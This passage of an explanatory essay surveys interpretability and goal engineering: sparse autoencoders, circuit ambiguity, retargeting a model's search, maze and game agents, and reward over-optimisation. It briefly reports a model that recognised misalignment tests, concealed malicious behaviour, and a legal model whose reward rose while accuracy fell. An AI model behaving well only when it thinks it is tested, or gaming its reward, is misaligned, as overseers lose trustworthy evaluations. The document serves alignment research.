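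An SAE trained on the later layers might nevertheless find a direction for giraffes, another for elephants and, with a larger dictionary, one for fat giraffes. The sparsity penalty encourages this, as it favoured a single merged direction for d, g and u in the robot. If all 50 numbers equal 0.5 for a giraffe, the penalty is 50 × 0.5 = 25 with separate directions, but only about 3.5 with a single giraffe direction.

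The giraffe direction would pass many tests. It would detect giraffes, and adding it in the right amount to a blank activation would make the network draw one. But setting the 50 numbers to suitable values would also make the network draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained none. A researcher who thought that the later layers worked with a list of animals would miss this ability. Reading the later weights would reveal the 50 numbers and therefore this ability.

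The usual reply is that a language model does thousands of different tasks, only a few of which are relevant to any given text. A dictionary that must cover them all may not have room for a thousand separate animals, so it may learn the 50 shared numbers instead. This makes the mistake less likely in a large model, but how much less depends on the size of the dictionary and the mix of tasks. To find out whether it has happened for a particular concept, researchers still have to look at what the later layers use.

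### Tacit representation

Some of a network's knowledge or goals may have no encoding to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave. A chess program may explicitly represent the board but not the rule for how knights move, and its circuits may simply produce legal knight moves. If every rule needed an explicit representation, the program would need further rules for applying each one, and so on without end.

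The same can be true of reasons and goals. A chess engine may prefer one move to another because it searched 200 moves ahead and found that the preferred move led to better positions. Its final choice is explicit somewhere, but the engine may have no state that represents the reason. Animals behave in ways that tend to spread their genes, although most of them don't represent that goal.

In a real example, the Sokoban network tends to take shorter paths, as its training rewarded it for doing, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its path channels don't encode path length. Paths grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the longer one. They used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths. Similarly, the diamond robot's preference consists in the weight that the pick-up rule gives to d, and none of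 its five entries represents a desire for diamonds.

Tacit representation doesn't undermine the evidence that networks encode many concepts explicitly. If researchers find an encoding of deception, that finding holds even if the model represents other things tacitly. But if they find no such encoding, they can't conclude that the model is unable to deceive, because it may represent deception tacitly. An account of how the network computes its behaviour could in principle cover both explicit and tacit representation, which is an advantage of this standard over a catalogue of directions.

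### Many explanations for one network

There may be no single correct account of the computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits that could compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. They found 85, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They then took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might implement them. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly under the interchange test used for causal abstraction, in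 a total of 159 different ways.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but more than one interpretation remained. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Part of this ambiguity comes from the tests. A circuit that can do the task alone isn't necessarily the only part of the full network that does it. If the robot had two copies of d, for example, either copy would pass, but the correct account would mention both. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that requires an explanation to account for every part of the network and justify any omissions.

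Researchers could still label the parts differently. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who sets the threshold at 0.5 will call it an OR gate, while one who sets it at 1.5 will call it an AND gate. The next layer's weights may show which distinction the network uses, or that it uses both. If it uses both, neither label is right, and the accurate description is that the neuron adds its inputs.

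In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without describing how either one works. They create variants of each network by altering components that don't affect the task, then compare the variants' activations. If the two networks share an algorithm, a variant of the first should be no more similar to the first than to the second. On models whose algorithms the researchers had written themselves, the average score was 0.43 among four algorithms that sort a list and 0.01 between those and two algorithms that count.

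The method can show that two models differ, but not which description of either model is correct. For language models, it relied on circuits identified in earlier studies, so a mistake in those studies could affect the result.

### The cost of a full account

Even if a correct account exists, it may take too much work to find. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes several days spent annotating printed activations by hand and a manual pass over the Dallas graph, which covers only one sentence. The Sokoban researchers inspected every channel of their network by hand, but a large language model is far too big to inspect this way.

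Sun and Toneva propose studying a small model in place of a large one when their test shows that the two share an algorithm. They tried this on sentences where the model must name the right person, such as who received a drink from John. Pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. They conclude that, for this task, it would be enough to interpret a model with 160 million parameters instead of one with 2.8 billion. This helps only with tasks the small model can do.

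A researcher can show that a certain component uses the concept without explaining the whole network, as the Sacramento experiment did. But to claim that nothing else uses it, or that no other route leads to the same behaviour, the researcher has to examine everything that might. In the robot, this means checking five weights. In a language model, the components that read the concept directly are fairly easy to list with the formula above, but those that read it indirectly may include most of the later network.

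### The pragmatic programme

Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that full explanation is the wrong aim. His main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared perfectly behaved in tests of misalignment, but it had recognised that they were tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". Subtracting this difference made the model stop treating the tests as tests, which made them informative again. Nanda points out that attempts at near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

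His team had a similar experience with SAEs, spending much of 2024 trying to improve their scores without learning whether they were useful. When it switched to practical tasks, it found that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but that probes and simple steering worked better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind. Nanda now wants researchers to choose a task they can measure today that resembles a problem they expect to matter later. He would let them follow their curiosity for a limited time, typically two weeks, but would then expect them to show on such a task that they have learned something true and useful.

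This is a strong argument about how to spend research time, and AxBench supports the claim about known concepts. But simple methods don't always work best. In the Sokoban network, editing the channels that researchers had identified by inspection worked better than editing along probes, and understanding what those channels did led to the change to the weights.

If Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when steered, the reason might be that it no longer believes it is being tested, or that the edit changed something else, such as its caution. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, but explaining how later parts of the network use the direction would do so more directly. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing representations such as "fake" and "fictional" could also bring out malicious behaviour that the model had concealed, which gives some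 independent support to the first explanation.

Testing a model on a measurable task can reveal only the routes that the task activates. The robot would pass many practical tests with objects that leave w at zero, but it would still pick up a stone that had a price tag. Nanda could reply that nobody knows how to read the weights of a large model well enough to find such a route, so this argument doesn't help anyone choose what to do now. But he doesn't reject explanation altogether. He imagines catching a model that has put a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. The model might just have been confused, and he thinks that people won't respond properly unless researchers can show what happened and why.

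## Proposals and experiments for setting a goal through an internal concept

Goal engineering requires an encoding of a concept and a part of the system that turns the encoding into choices. In the diamond robot, that part is the pick-up rule, which is easy to rewire. Moving the weight from d to b makes the robot pick up whatever it sees in bright light. In a more capable system, the choices might come from planning, and researchers have proposed several places to insert the concept.

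### Retargeting a search

The best-known proposal is "Just Retarget the Search", which the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) described in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. One of its two assumptions is that the system has learned a concept that matches the intended target, such as human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction). This assumption relies on some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many kinds of learner, including people, arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts.

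The other assumption is that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the system. A route planner, for example, accepts any start and destination, and it can call itself on parts of a problem. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for one from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Such a search is retargetable because a user can change the destination without changing the planner.

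Given both assumptions, Wentworth's method has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the intended target.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it looks for ways to achieve the target.

This would solve the inner alignment problem, where a system may pursue a different goal from the one its designers trained it for, but not the outer alignment problem of choosing the right goal.

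Wentworth expects that engineers may find no single concept for the target and have to describe it using several of the system's concepts. They may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned system from emerging first. He doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He argues that if either assumption fails, many rival plans may fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search may not be very dangerous.

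### Goals selected from learned knowledge

In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Seth Herd treats Wentworth's proposal as one of a family of related proposals. Alignment work on neural networks has mostly used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour in the hope that the right goal will form. Herd would instead let the system learn by any method until it has good concepts, and then select some of them as goals. He compares this to teaching an alien what kindness is. Showing it examples of people helping each other might work, but the alien could think they were examples of charity. If we could read its mind, we could wait until it thought of kindness and then tell it that this was the concept we meant.

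The family also includes Herd's preferred approach, telling a language model agent its goal in words. When a reader objected that ordinary reinforcement learning may also select among concepts a model has already learned, Herd agreed and suggested that "explicit goal selection" might have been a better name.

Herd's approach works only if engineers can pause training after the system has learned the concept but before it becomes dangerous. He thinks this is feasible because deep networks learn fairly predictably. He also warns that the meaning of an encoding can change if any part of the network keeps learning.

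### A critic that favours one concept

The third member of the family is a plan by Byrnes (2023), who sets it out in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. It concerns future systems that learn roughly as the brain does. One part of such a system has thoughts, including thoughts about possible plans, and another part, the critic, scores them. The system carries out plans that score well. As a simple model, Byrnes suggests that the score is a weighted sum over the concepts in the thought:

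V(thought) = Σ_i a_i v_i

Here a_i is how strongly the thought involves concept i, and v_i is the value the critic attaches to that concept. Byrnes asks readers to imagine that the person they admire most tells them the moon is wonderful, and that they come to love it too. They would then find moon-themed trading cards and astronaut training more attractive, because the thought of each involves the moon. Similarly, an engineer could give "human flourishing" a very high value in the critic and set all other values to zero.

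To find the concept, the engineer might show the system videos and record which neurons are active when a character says "human flourishing". Byrnes notes that these neurons might instead encode "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'". If the engineer mistakenly gives this encoding a value of 10, a plan to play recordings of the words all day scores 10, and a plan to cure a disease without anyone saying them scores 0. Before editing the critic, Byrnes therefore wants to check when the neurons are active and what they connect to. These checks correspond to the standards of generalisation and downstream use.

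In *we have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023), Herd summarizes the plan as evoking the concept in the part of the system that learns, then setting the weights that lead from it to the critic. Byrnes thinks the target has to be a single concept. A goal such as increasing the total well-being of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are, is a chain of thoughts with no single encoding to edit.

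Setting all other values to zero creates a further problem. A system that attaches no value to recharging its battery will recharge only if it works out each time that this serves human flourishing. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade gradually, while the system's normal learning passes some of the new value on to useful steps. But the system would then value those steps for their own sake, and he admits it might pursue them at the expense of human flourishing.

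Another option is to put the concept into the reward signal. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this by using a model's internal features to supervise training on open-ended tasks. Each option requires something different of the encoding.

| Where the concept goes | What the encoding has to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The input that tells a search what to look for | Stand for the target in a form the search accepts | The search finds ways to achieve a correlate |
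| The critic's values | Be active in thoughts about achieving the target | Plans that only mention the target score well |
| The reward signal | Keep tracking the concept while training pushes the readout up | The network learns to raise the readout without the concept |
| The prompt of a language model | Respond to the words in the intended sense | The model interprets the words differently |

### Moving the cheese

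Researchers have redirected small networks without fully understanding how they work. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an early example, a network with 3.5 million parameters that finds cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

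A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. Mini and colleagues found by inspection that 11 of them track the position of the cheese. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. At the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the network's preferred move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the route mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

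The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value at a position of their choice. The network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the n moves along the direct path to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the average score over all possible targets was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the network has only a 1.3% chance of making all ten moves without a detour. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

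The experiment shows that someone can redirect a network after identifying only part of an encoding, but it is less clear that the edit changed the network's goal. Mini and colleagues call the channels goal representations, which is reasonable if the goal is a place in the maze. If the goal is cheese, the edit resembles giving the network a false belief about where the cheese is. Another edit subtracted the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. This made the network much less likely to seek the cheese, but often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from it. Adding the difference didn't make the network seek cheese more.

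### Transplanting weights

A later experiment, inspired by Wentworth's proposal, used an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researcher trained linear probes to predict the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw game state, since a player's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Steering the activations along the probes' directions didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

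The researcher concluded that the agent doesn't explicitly represent its goals. The equal performance of the two kinds of probe can't establish this, because an agent may well represent something that is also obvious from the game state. The failed steering is better evidence, but it applies only to the directions the probes found.

The researcher had more success with the agent's weights. After fine-tuning the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, the researcher copied small sets of the fine-tuned weights into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on the new task.

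Transplanting the weights changed what the agent pursued, and nobody had to understand how it encodes cows. But the weights came from training on the new reward, so the method can only install goals that have already been trained. The weights were also specific to each goal, and the researcher found no single place in the agent where any goal could be inserted. The transplant seems to have strengthened reflexes, such as attacking nearby cows, instead of redirecting a planner. The Sokoban network does plan, but its game has no realistic alternative goal.

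### Goals in language models

Language models have learned far more concepts than these agents, so engineers would have more potential goals to choose from. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) searched the attention heads of Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model, for how it represents the next step in a list of programming tasks.

To find the relevant heads, they used pairs of prompts. One might ask for C++ code that checks whether a word is a palindrome, and the other for Python code that checks for duplicate letters. They copied the outputs of some heads from the first run to the second, and searched for a set that would make the model start writing a palindrome check in Python. Because the languages differed, copying the words of the code would not have been enough. The search selected 122 heads.

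They then tested these heads on 253 task lists. Outputs recorded from the heads shortly before the model began a step in Python could make it carry out the same step in C++ in up to 96% of cases. The judge model counted even partial implementations as successes, so the rate for complete ones may be lower. Still, the encoding is present before the model writes the code for the step, and the model can use it to write that code in a different language, which makes it more like a goal than a memorised string of words.

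Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested which heads need access to the task description. When they hid the description of the step from about 93% of the heads in the upper layers but not from the 122, the model still did the step about as well as before. Performance also stayed largely intact when they hid the description from only the 122 heads, and it fell sharply only when they hid it from a broader set of 250. The model apparently has backups, so an engineer who rewired just the 122 heads might leave the old goal in place elsewhere.

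How the model stays on one step while writing many words of code also matters. A transformer can't simply carry a state forward, because each transfer to a later word uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task description and compares it with the code so far to compute what remains. They redirected the model mid-step by controlling what the 122 heads read from the description. If the proposal is right, a single edit to the activations probably won't last, because the model will soon recompute the old goal from the prompt. An engineer would have to repeat the edit or change what the model reads.

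Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied how an agent encodes a goal that takes many steps to reach. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through a grid to a goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from its activations, including the approximate location of the goal, and its moves mostly fitted this map. These results come from probes, so they don't show that editing the encoded location would send the agent somewhere else. As the model reasoned, the information in its activations shifted from the layout and the longer plan towards the next move, so the effect of an edit may depend on when the engineer makes it.

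The agent was also attracted to keys it did not need. In grids where the researchers placed a key but no door, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Changing the encoded location of the goal square might not remove this attraction.

Some edits to agents change behaviour without changing a goal. For example, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025) makes agents more or less ethical by specifying their responses to a set of inputs. The edited model must respond to all other inputs as the original did. By contrast, an agent with a new goal would act differently wherever the goal matters, including on inputs outside the set.

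### Is there a goal to rewrite?

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Rohin Shah objected that the systems we care about probably won't contain a retargetable search. He considers the idea that they will a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, with little evidence in its favour. Search also takes a lot of computation compared with learned rules of thumb. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans and choose the best, but then most of the work is in generating those ten, and changing how the system chooses among them may achieve little.

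Wentworth replied that people have a retargetable search. He gave the example of a colleague who had to resolve neighbours' complaints about a party, find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and ship books abroad before Christmas. Nobody could have a separate reflex for each of these tasks. Wentworth accepts that people act mostly out of habit, and that someone with a search permanently fixed on one target would be very different from a normal human.

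Shah then asked what sets the search's target at any given moment. If engineers could replace this part with a fixed concept without crippling the system, he asked, why wouldn't training already have replaced it with a fixed concept of reward? Wentworth answered that the search calls itself on smaller problems, and that engineers need to fix only the target of the outermost call. The system could still set itself subgoals, as the route planner does with Sacramento. Shah agreed that a system could work like this and saw no strong reason for retargeting to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

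The experiments don't settle the question. The Craftax agent fits Shah's expectation, since it seems to have a separate set of reflexes for each goal. The coding model is closer to what Wentworth has in mind, because the same 122 heads can carry many different steps. But those steps come from the user's prompt, and models of this size don't reliably follow those steps when they meet obstacles. Byrnes pointed out in the comments on Wentworth's post that the assumption would also hold if programmers built the search themselves.

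Shah also prefers methods that still work when interpretability tools are weak. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, one could point out that its opponent's active neurons suggest the opponent is thinking about pathogens. This might be useful even if nobody could find the opponent's goal, whereas retargeting requires engineers to locate both the concept and the search.

### Heuristics for the old goal

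Even if a system does search, it may rely on heuristics that suit only its old goal. Shah and Wentworth discussed this using A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* decides which square n to explore next by choosing the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of reaching n from the start and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost to the destination. Suppose the search starts at (0, 0), the destination is (10, 0), and h is the straight-line distance to the destination. The squares (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both three steps from the start, but h is 7 for the first and about 10.4 for the second, so the search tries (3, 0) first. If an engineer moves the destination to (0, 10) but leaves the old values of h in place, the search will still try (3, 0) first, although that is now the wrong way.

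Wentworth replied that a system can generate heuristics for new goals by relaxing the problem. For example, if we ignore the walls of a maze, the distance left to travel is the straight-line distance, which we can calculate for any destination. Many other heuristics depend on the environment, not the goal. Shah doubted that a network trained for a single goal would keep its heuristics so general, because heuristics tailored to that goal would be more efficient.

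Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were changed from winning to something about its number of pawns, it could still search through moves. But its heuristics for judging which moves tend to win wouldn't help, and it would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. One reply was that the greatest danger comes from general systems, which can't depend so heavily on heuristics for a single task. Another was that a retargeted system only has to pursue its new goal well enough, not as well as the old one. The commenter who gave the example thought the gap in performance might be too large for the system to compete with unedited ones.

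The maze network provides some evidence for the objection. The edits worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top right corner, as one would expect if the rest of the network was still adapted to where the cheese had been during training.

If retargeting fails for this reason, finding the search and its target could still be useful. One commenter suggested that developers could detect the wrong target early in training, adjust the training process and start again. This would be slower than editing the goal directly, but it wouldn't leave the system with heuristics for the wrong goal.

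### A concept too fuzzy to point at

Alignment researchers call another difficulty the pointer resolution problem. For example, an 18th-century altruist might ask whether animals have souls to decide whether it is right to eat them. The question is about something real, such as whether animals can suffer, but "soul" is a poor concept for it. An AI system's concepts may be just as imprecise, because training makes them only as accurate as the training task requires.

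A retargeted system may behave correctly at first but go wrong as it learns more. Suppose the diamond robot learns chemistry after an engineer has made d its goal. It now has one concept for crystals of carbon and another for hard, glittering things. d fits both equally well in the original data, and the edit doesn't determine which one the robot will pursue.

If the system has no suitable concept, engineers may be able to construct one from the concepts it has. *alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2023) gives the example of a system that has no concept of a human but has concepts of feathers and walking on two legs. Engineers could define a human as a featherless biped, but a plucked chicken also fits this definition, so they would have to exclude chickens too, and each added condition may have its own counterexamples. The description is longer if the system doesn't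 share our concepts. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, while a definition that combines three takes about 60, plus the logic that connects them.

One response is to retarget the system at every step of training, for instance by making the target part of the reward signal. Training would then reward the system for refining the concepts that matter for its goal. But the engineers would need their own good specification of the target, and training on a poor one could be dangerous.

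Byrnes originally had no solution for what happens when "human flourishing" splits into several concepts, and hoped it would turn out well. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he writes that such plans have severe issues that may or may not be solvable. His main worry is that a one-time edit seems to clash with a system that keeps learning, meets new situations and extends its concepts to cover them.

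Herd prefers a more forgiving goal, which he describes as "do what I mean, and check with me". The system wouldn't need a perfect concept of human flourishing, because people could correct it when its understanding was wrong. However, Byrnes argues that the encoding of such a goal may be particularly hard to find. Engineers can look for the encoding of "human flourishing" by showing the system videos, but to find the encoding of "I am being helpful and accepting correction", they would have to catch the system doing so sincerely. They can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it is sincere.

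## Which standard goal engineering needs

How well someone needs to understand an encoding depends on how serious an error would be, which varies greatly across four uses of an encoding.

- Informing a person: a reviewer looks at the encoding's value, for example to decide which conversations to check for fraud. An error misleads the reviewer about one case, which the reviewer can often check by other means.
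- Steering: an engineer uses the encoding to nudge a model's outputs. An error spoils some outputs, but people can see them and turn the steering off.
- Training signal: a training process rewards a network when the encoding's value is high. The process builds any error into the network's weights and reinforces further outputs that exploit it.
- Target of a planner: a system compares many plans and carries out the one with the highest value. An error becomes part of what the system pursues.

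| Standard | Informing a person | Steering | Training signal | Target of a planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Irrelevant, unless the readout runs on rebuilt activations | Irrelevant: steering leaves the rest of the activation as it was | Helps: training may move the concept into the part left out | Helps: the part left out may contain a rival goal |
| Prediction | Required: the value has to tell the reviewer something true | Helps: it finds candidate directions, but many of them control nothing | Required: the readout is the reward | Helps: it weeds out poor candidates, but average accuracy reveals little about the winning plan |
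| Intervention | Helps: it shows that the model uses what the reviewer sees | Required: steering is an intervention | Helps: if behaviour doesn't depend on the encoding, training can raise one without the other | Required: the system's choices have to depend on the encoding |
| Generalisation | Required for the cases the reviewer will meet | Required for the prompts in use | Required for the outputs that training will reach | Required for the plans that a search will pick out |
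| Downstream use | Helps only when the reviewer can't check the case in another way | Helps: it explains side effects | Helps: it reveals ways to raise the readout without the behaviour | Required at least in part: another route could override the goal |

The ratings for the first two uses have experimental support. For example, many directions that detect a concept fail to steer, so prediction helps with steering but does not ensure it. Steering also needs generalisation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusal, where an edit that makes a model refuse the tested prompts may not work against new jailbreaks. The ratings for planners rest mostly on argument, because the networks that researchers have redirected so far were small or took their goals from a prompt.

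All four uses require generalisation, but it becomes harder to achieve from left to right. The new cases a reviewer sees mostly arise independently of the encoding. Training and planning generate new cases by searching for high values, including those that are high by mistake.

### Choosing the highest-scoring plan

The argument for a stricter standard has three steps:

1. The system compares many plans and selects the one for which the encoding is highest.
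2. This selection favours plans for which the encoding is high although the concept is absent.
3. So the encoding's average accuracy doesn't limit how often the selected plan is wrong.

The first step describes an idealised planner, and the argument applies to real systems only as far as they search.

The second step needs an assumption that doesn't hold for the original diamond robot. Its entry d equals 1 for both diamonds and cubic zirconia, so an imitation can tie with a diamond but can't beat it. Suppose one plan in ten leads to a diamond and one in 1,000 leads to an imitation. If the robot breaks ties at random, it ends up with an imitation about 1% of the time, however many plans it compares.

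The problem appears once the encoding has degrees. Suppose d now measures how hard and brilliant a stone is. Real diamonds reach 1, but an imitation designed to sparkle reaches 1.2. A single imitation among the plans is then enough to win. If each plan independently has a chance q of leading to an imitation, the chance that the best-scoring of N plans does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Plans compared | Chance that an imitation wins, if one plan in 1,000 is an imitation | How rare imitations must be to keep this chance at 1% |
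|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The encoding is equally accurate in every row of the middle column. Random tests can't easily establish the accuracy that a large search requires. To be 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a million is an imitation, testers would have to check about three million random plans and find no imitations.

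The formula can overestimate or underestimate the risk. If imitations occur only in one shop that the robot rarely visits, its plans will usually contain none, and the true risk is lower. If the planner improves its plans step by step instead of drawing them at random, it may reach imitations that random sampling would almost never produce, and the true risk may be higher.

The third step has a mathematical basis in research on best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a scoring model picks one. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true value of the winner as

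V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

Here u is an answer's rank by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and Q(u) is the average true value of answers at that rank. Selection weights each rank by the factor N u^(N−1). With N = 64, about half the weight falls on the top 1% of scores, so an error confined to that 1% can spoil the result while barely changing an average over all answers.

They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose two scoring models do equally well at every rank except the top fraction δ. The average true values of their winners then differ by at most

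(r_max − r_min)(1 − (1 − δ)^N)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible true values. This is the same expression as in the diamond example. For a small search it is a useful guarantee, because it is at most Nδ times the range of values. Once N is much larger than 1/δ, it guarantees almost nothing.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

Most of the experimental evidence comes from reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. A typical reward model is a language model with an extra output that turns its activation into a single score. It is similar to a probe, although training usually adjusts the whole network and not only the added output.

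Over-optimisation occurs when a system gets higher scores from the reward model while the true quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to supply the preferences and judge the results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold reward first rose with √K and then fell, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised system's answers and the original system's. For best-of-N selection, K is conventionally log N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing the best of 10,000 answers gives a K of only about 8.2.

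Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons in the data. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. To test this, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then searched over up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward closely followed √log M, which rises by only 40% when the data increase 500-fold. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the evidence for strongly diminishing returns is better than the evidence for the exact formula. The gold model is also a neural network, and people might disagree with both it and the models trained on its preferences.

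*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that shows how large the gap between reward and accuracy can become. As a legal reasoning model trained, its reward rose and its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. But its accuracy on 320 new examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 changed in the other direction.

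Such failures don't always happen. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. The top eighth of answers by score was correct less often than the average answer in only six combinations, all on the same coding task. With three of those reward models, choosing the highest-scoring answer was worse than choosing one at random, however many answers were compared. An ordinary measure of ranking accuracy predicted where a smaller search would help almost as well as the measure Gui and colleagues proposed. Average accuracy is therefore no guarantee, but it was a good warning sign in these data. We can't tell from 32 answers per prompt what would happen in a search over 10,000.

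Whether more search helps depends on how the errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues prove this for scores that equal a bounded true value plus an independent error:

- Normally distributed errors: the winner keeps getting better as N grows.
- Errors with somewhat heavier, exponential tails: the improvement levels off.
- Errors with very heavy tails: the winner eventually becomes no better than a random choice, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an extreme error than from a good answer.

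If errors vary more for bad answers than for good ones, selection can be worse than random even when the errors are normally distributed. This could easily happen with plans, since an encoding learned from sensible plans may respond erratically to strange ones. Nobody has established which kind of error a large model's internal concepts have.

*Features as Rewards* is the closest experiment to using an internal concept as a target. It aimed to reduce invented claims by the chat version of Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained probes to imitate another model's judgements of whether Gemma had properly corrected or withdrawn a claim, and rewarded Gemma when the probes responded strongly. The full system, which also monitored Gemma's text and chose the best of 32 corrections, made 58% fewer invented claims. The trained model alone accounted for only 10 of those 58 percentage points. When the researchers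 used the probes to choose among the untrained model's corrections, the results kept improving up to 256 candidates.

This is good evidence that moderate optimisation of an internal readout can work. However, the probes had learned the judgements of the same model that graded the results, so that model's consistent mistakes could go unnoticed, although the researchers did check samples by hand.

### Testing where the search will look

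These results suggest a more suitable test for a planner's target. Instead of sampling plans at random, testers can search for plans with high scores and check whether the concept is really present in the best ones. Gui and colleagues define a measure of this kind, which they call tail excess:

T = average true value among the top-scoring answers − average true value among all answers

Suppose half of all plans lead to a diamond, but only a fifth of the top 1% do. The tail excess is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so choosing a plan from the top 1% is worse than choosing one at random. A probe could still have high average accuracy on the same plans.

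This test checks generalisation to new inputs, which are chosen by the same process that will later exploit the errors. It has to use at least as much search as the planner will, because Gui and colleagues prove that no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline in a larger pool. Someone also has to be able to recognise a bad plan, which is easy for program code that passes or fails a test but much harder for a ten-year plan for human flourishing.

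For a sufficiently capable optimiser, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that hardly any fixed objective about outcomes will be safe. They prove that a safe objective must satisfy

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D / p

The left-hand side is the number of bits of information that the objective r̂ contains about r*, what its designer wants. The number p is the chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach. D grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary objective get worse compared with the safety threshold. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 4 million bits. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to rank a safe outcome highest in each of a huge number of situations.

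The bound covers everything the encoding contains about the designer's wishes, including what the network learned from its training data. Pointing at a concept that the system has already learned doesn't avoid the problem, because pointing takes few bits only if learning has already supplied the rest of that information.

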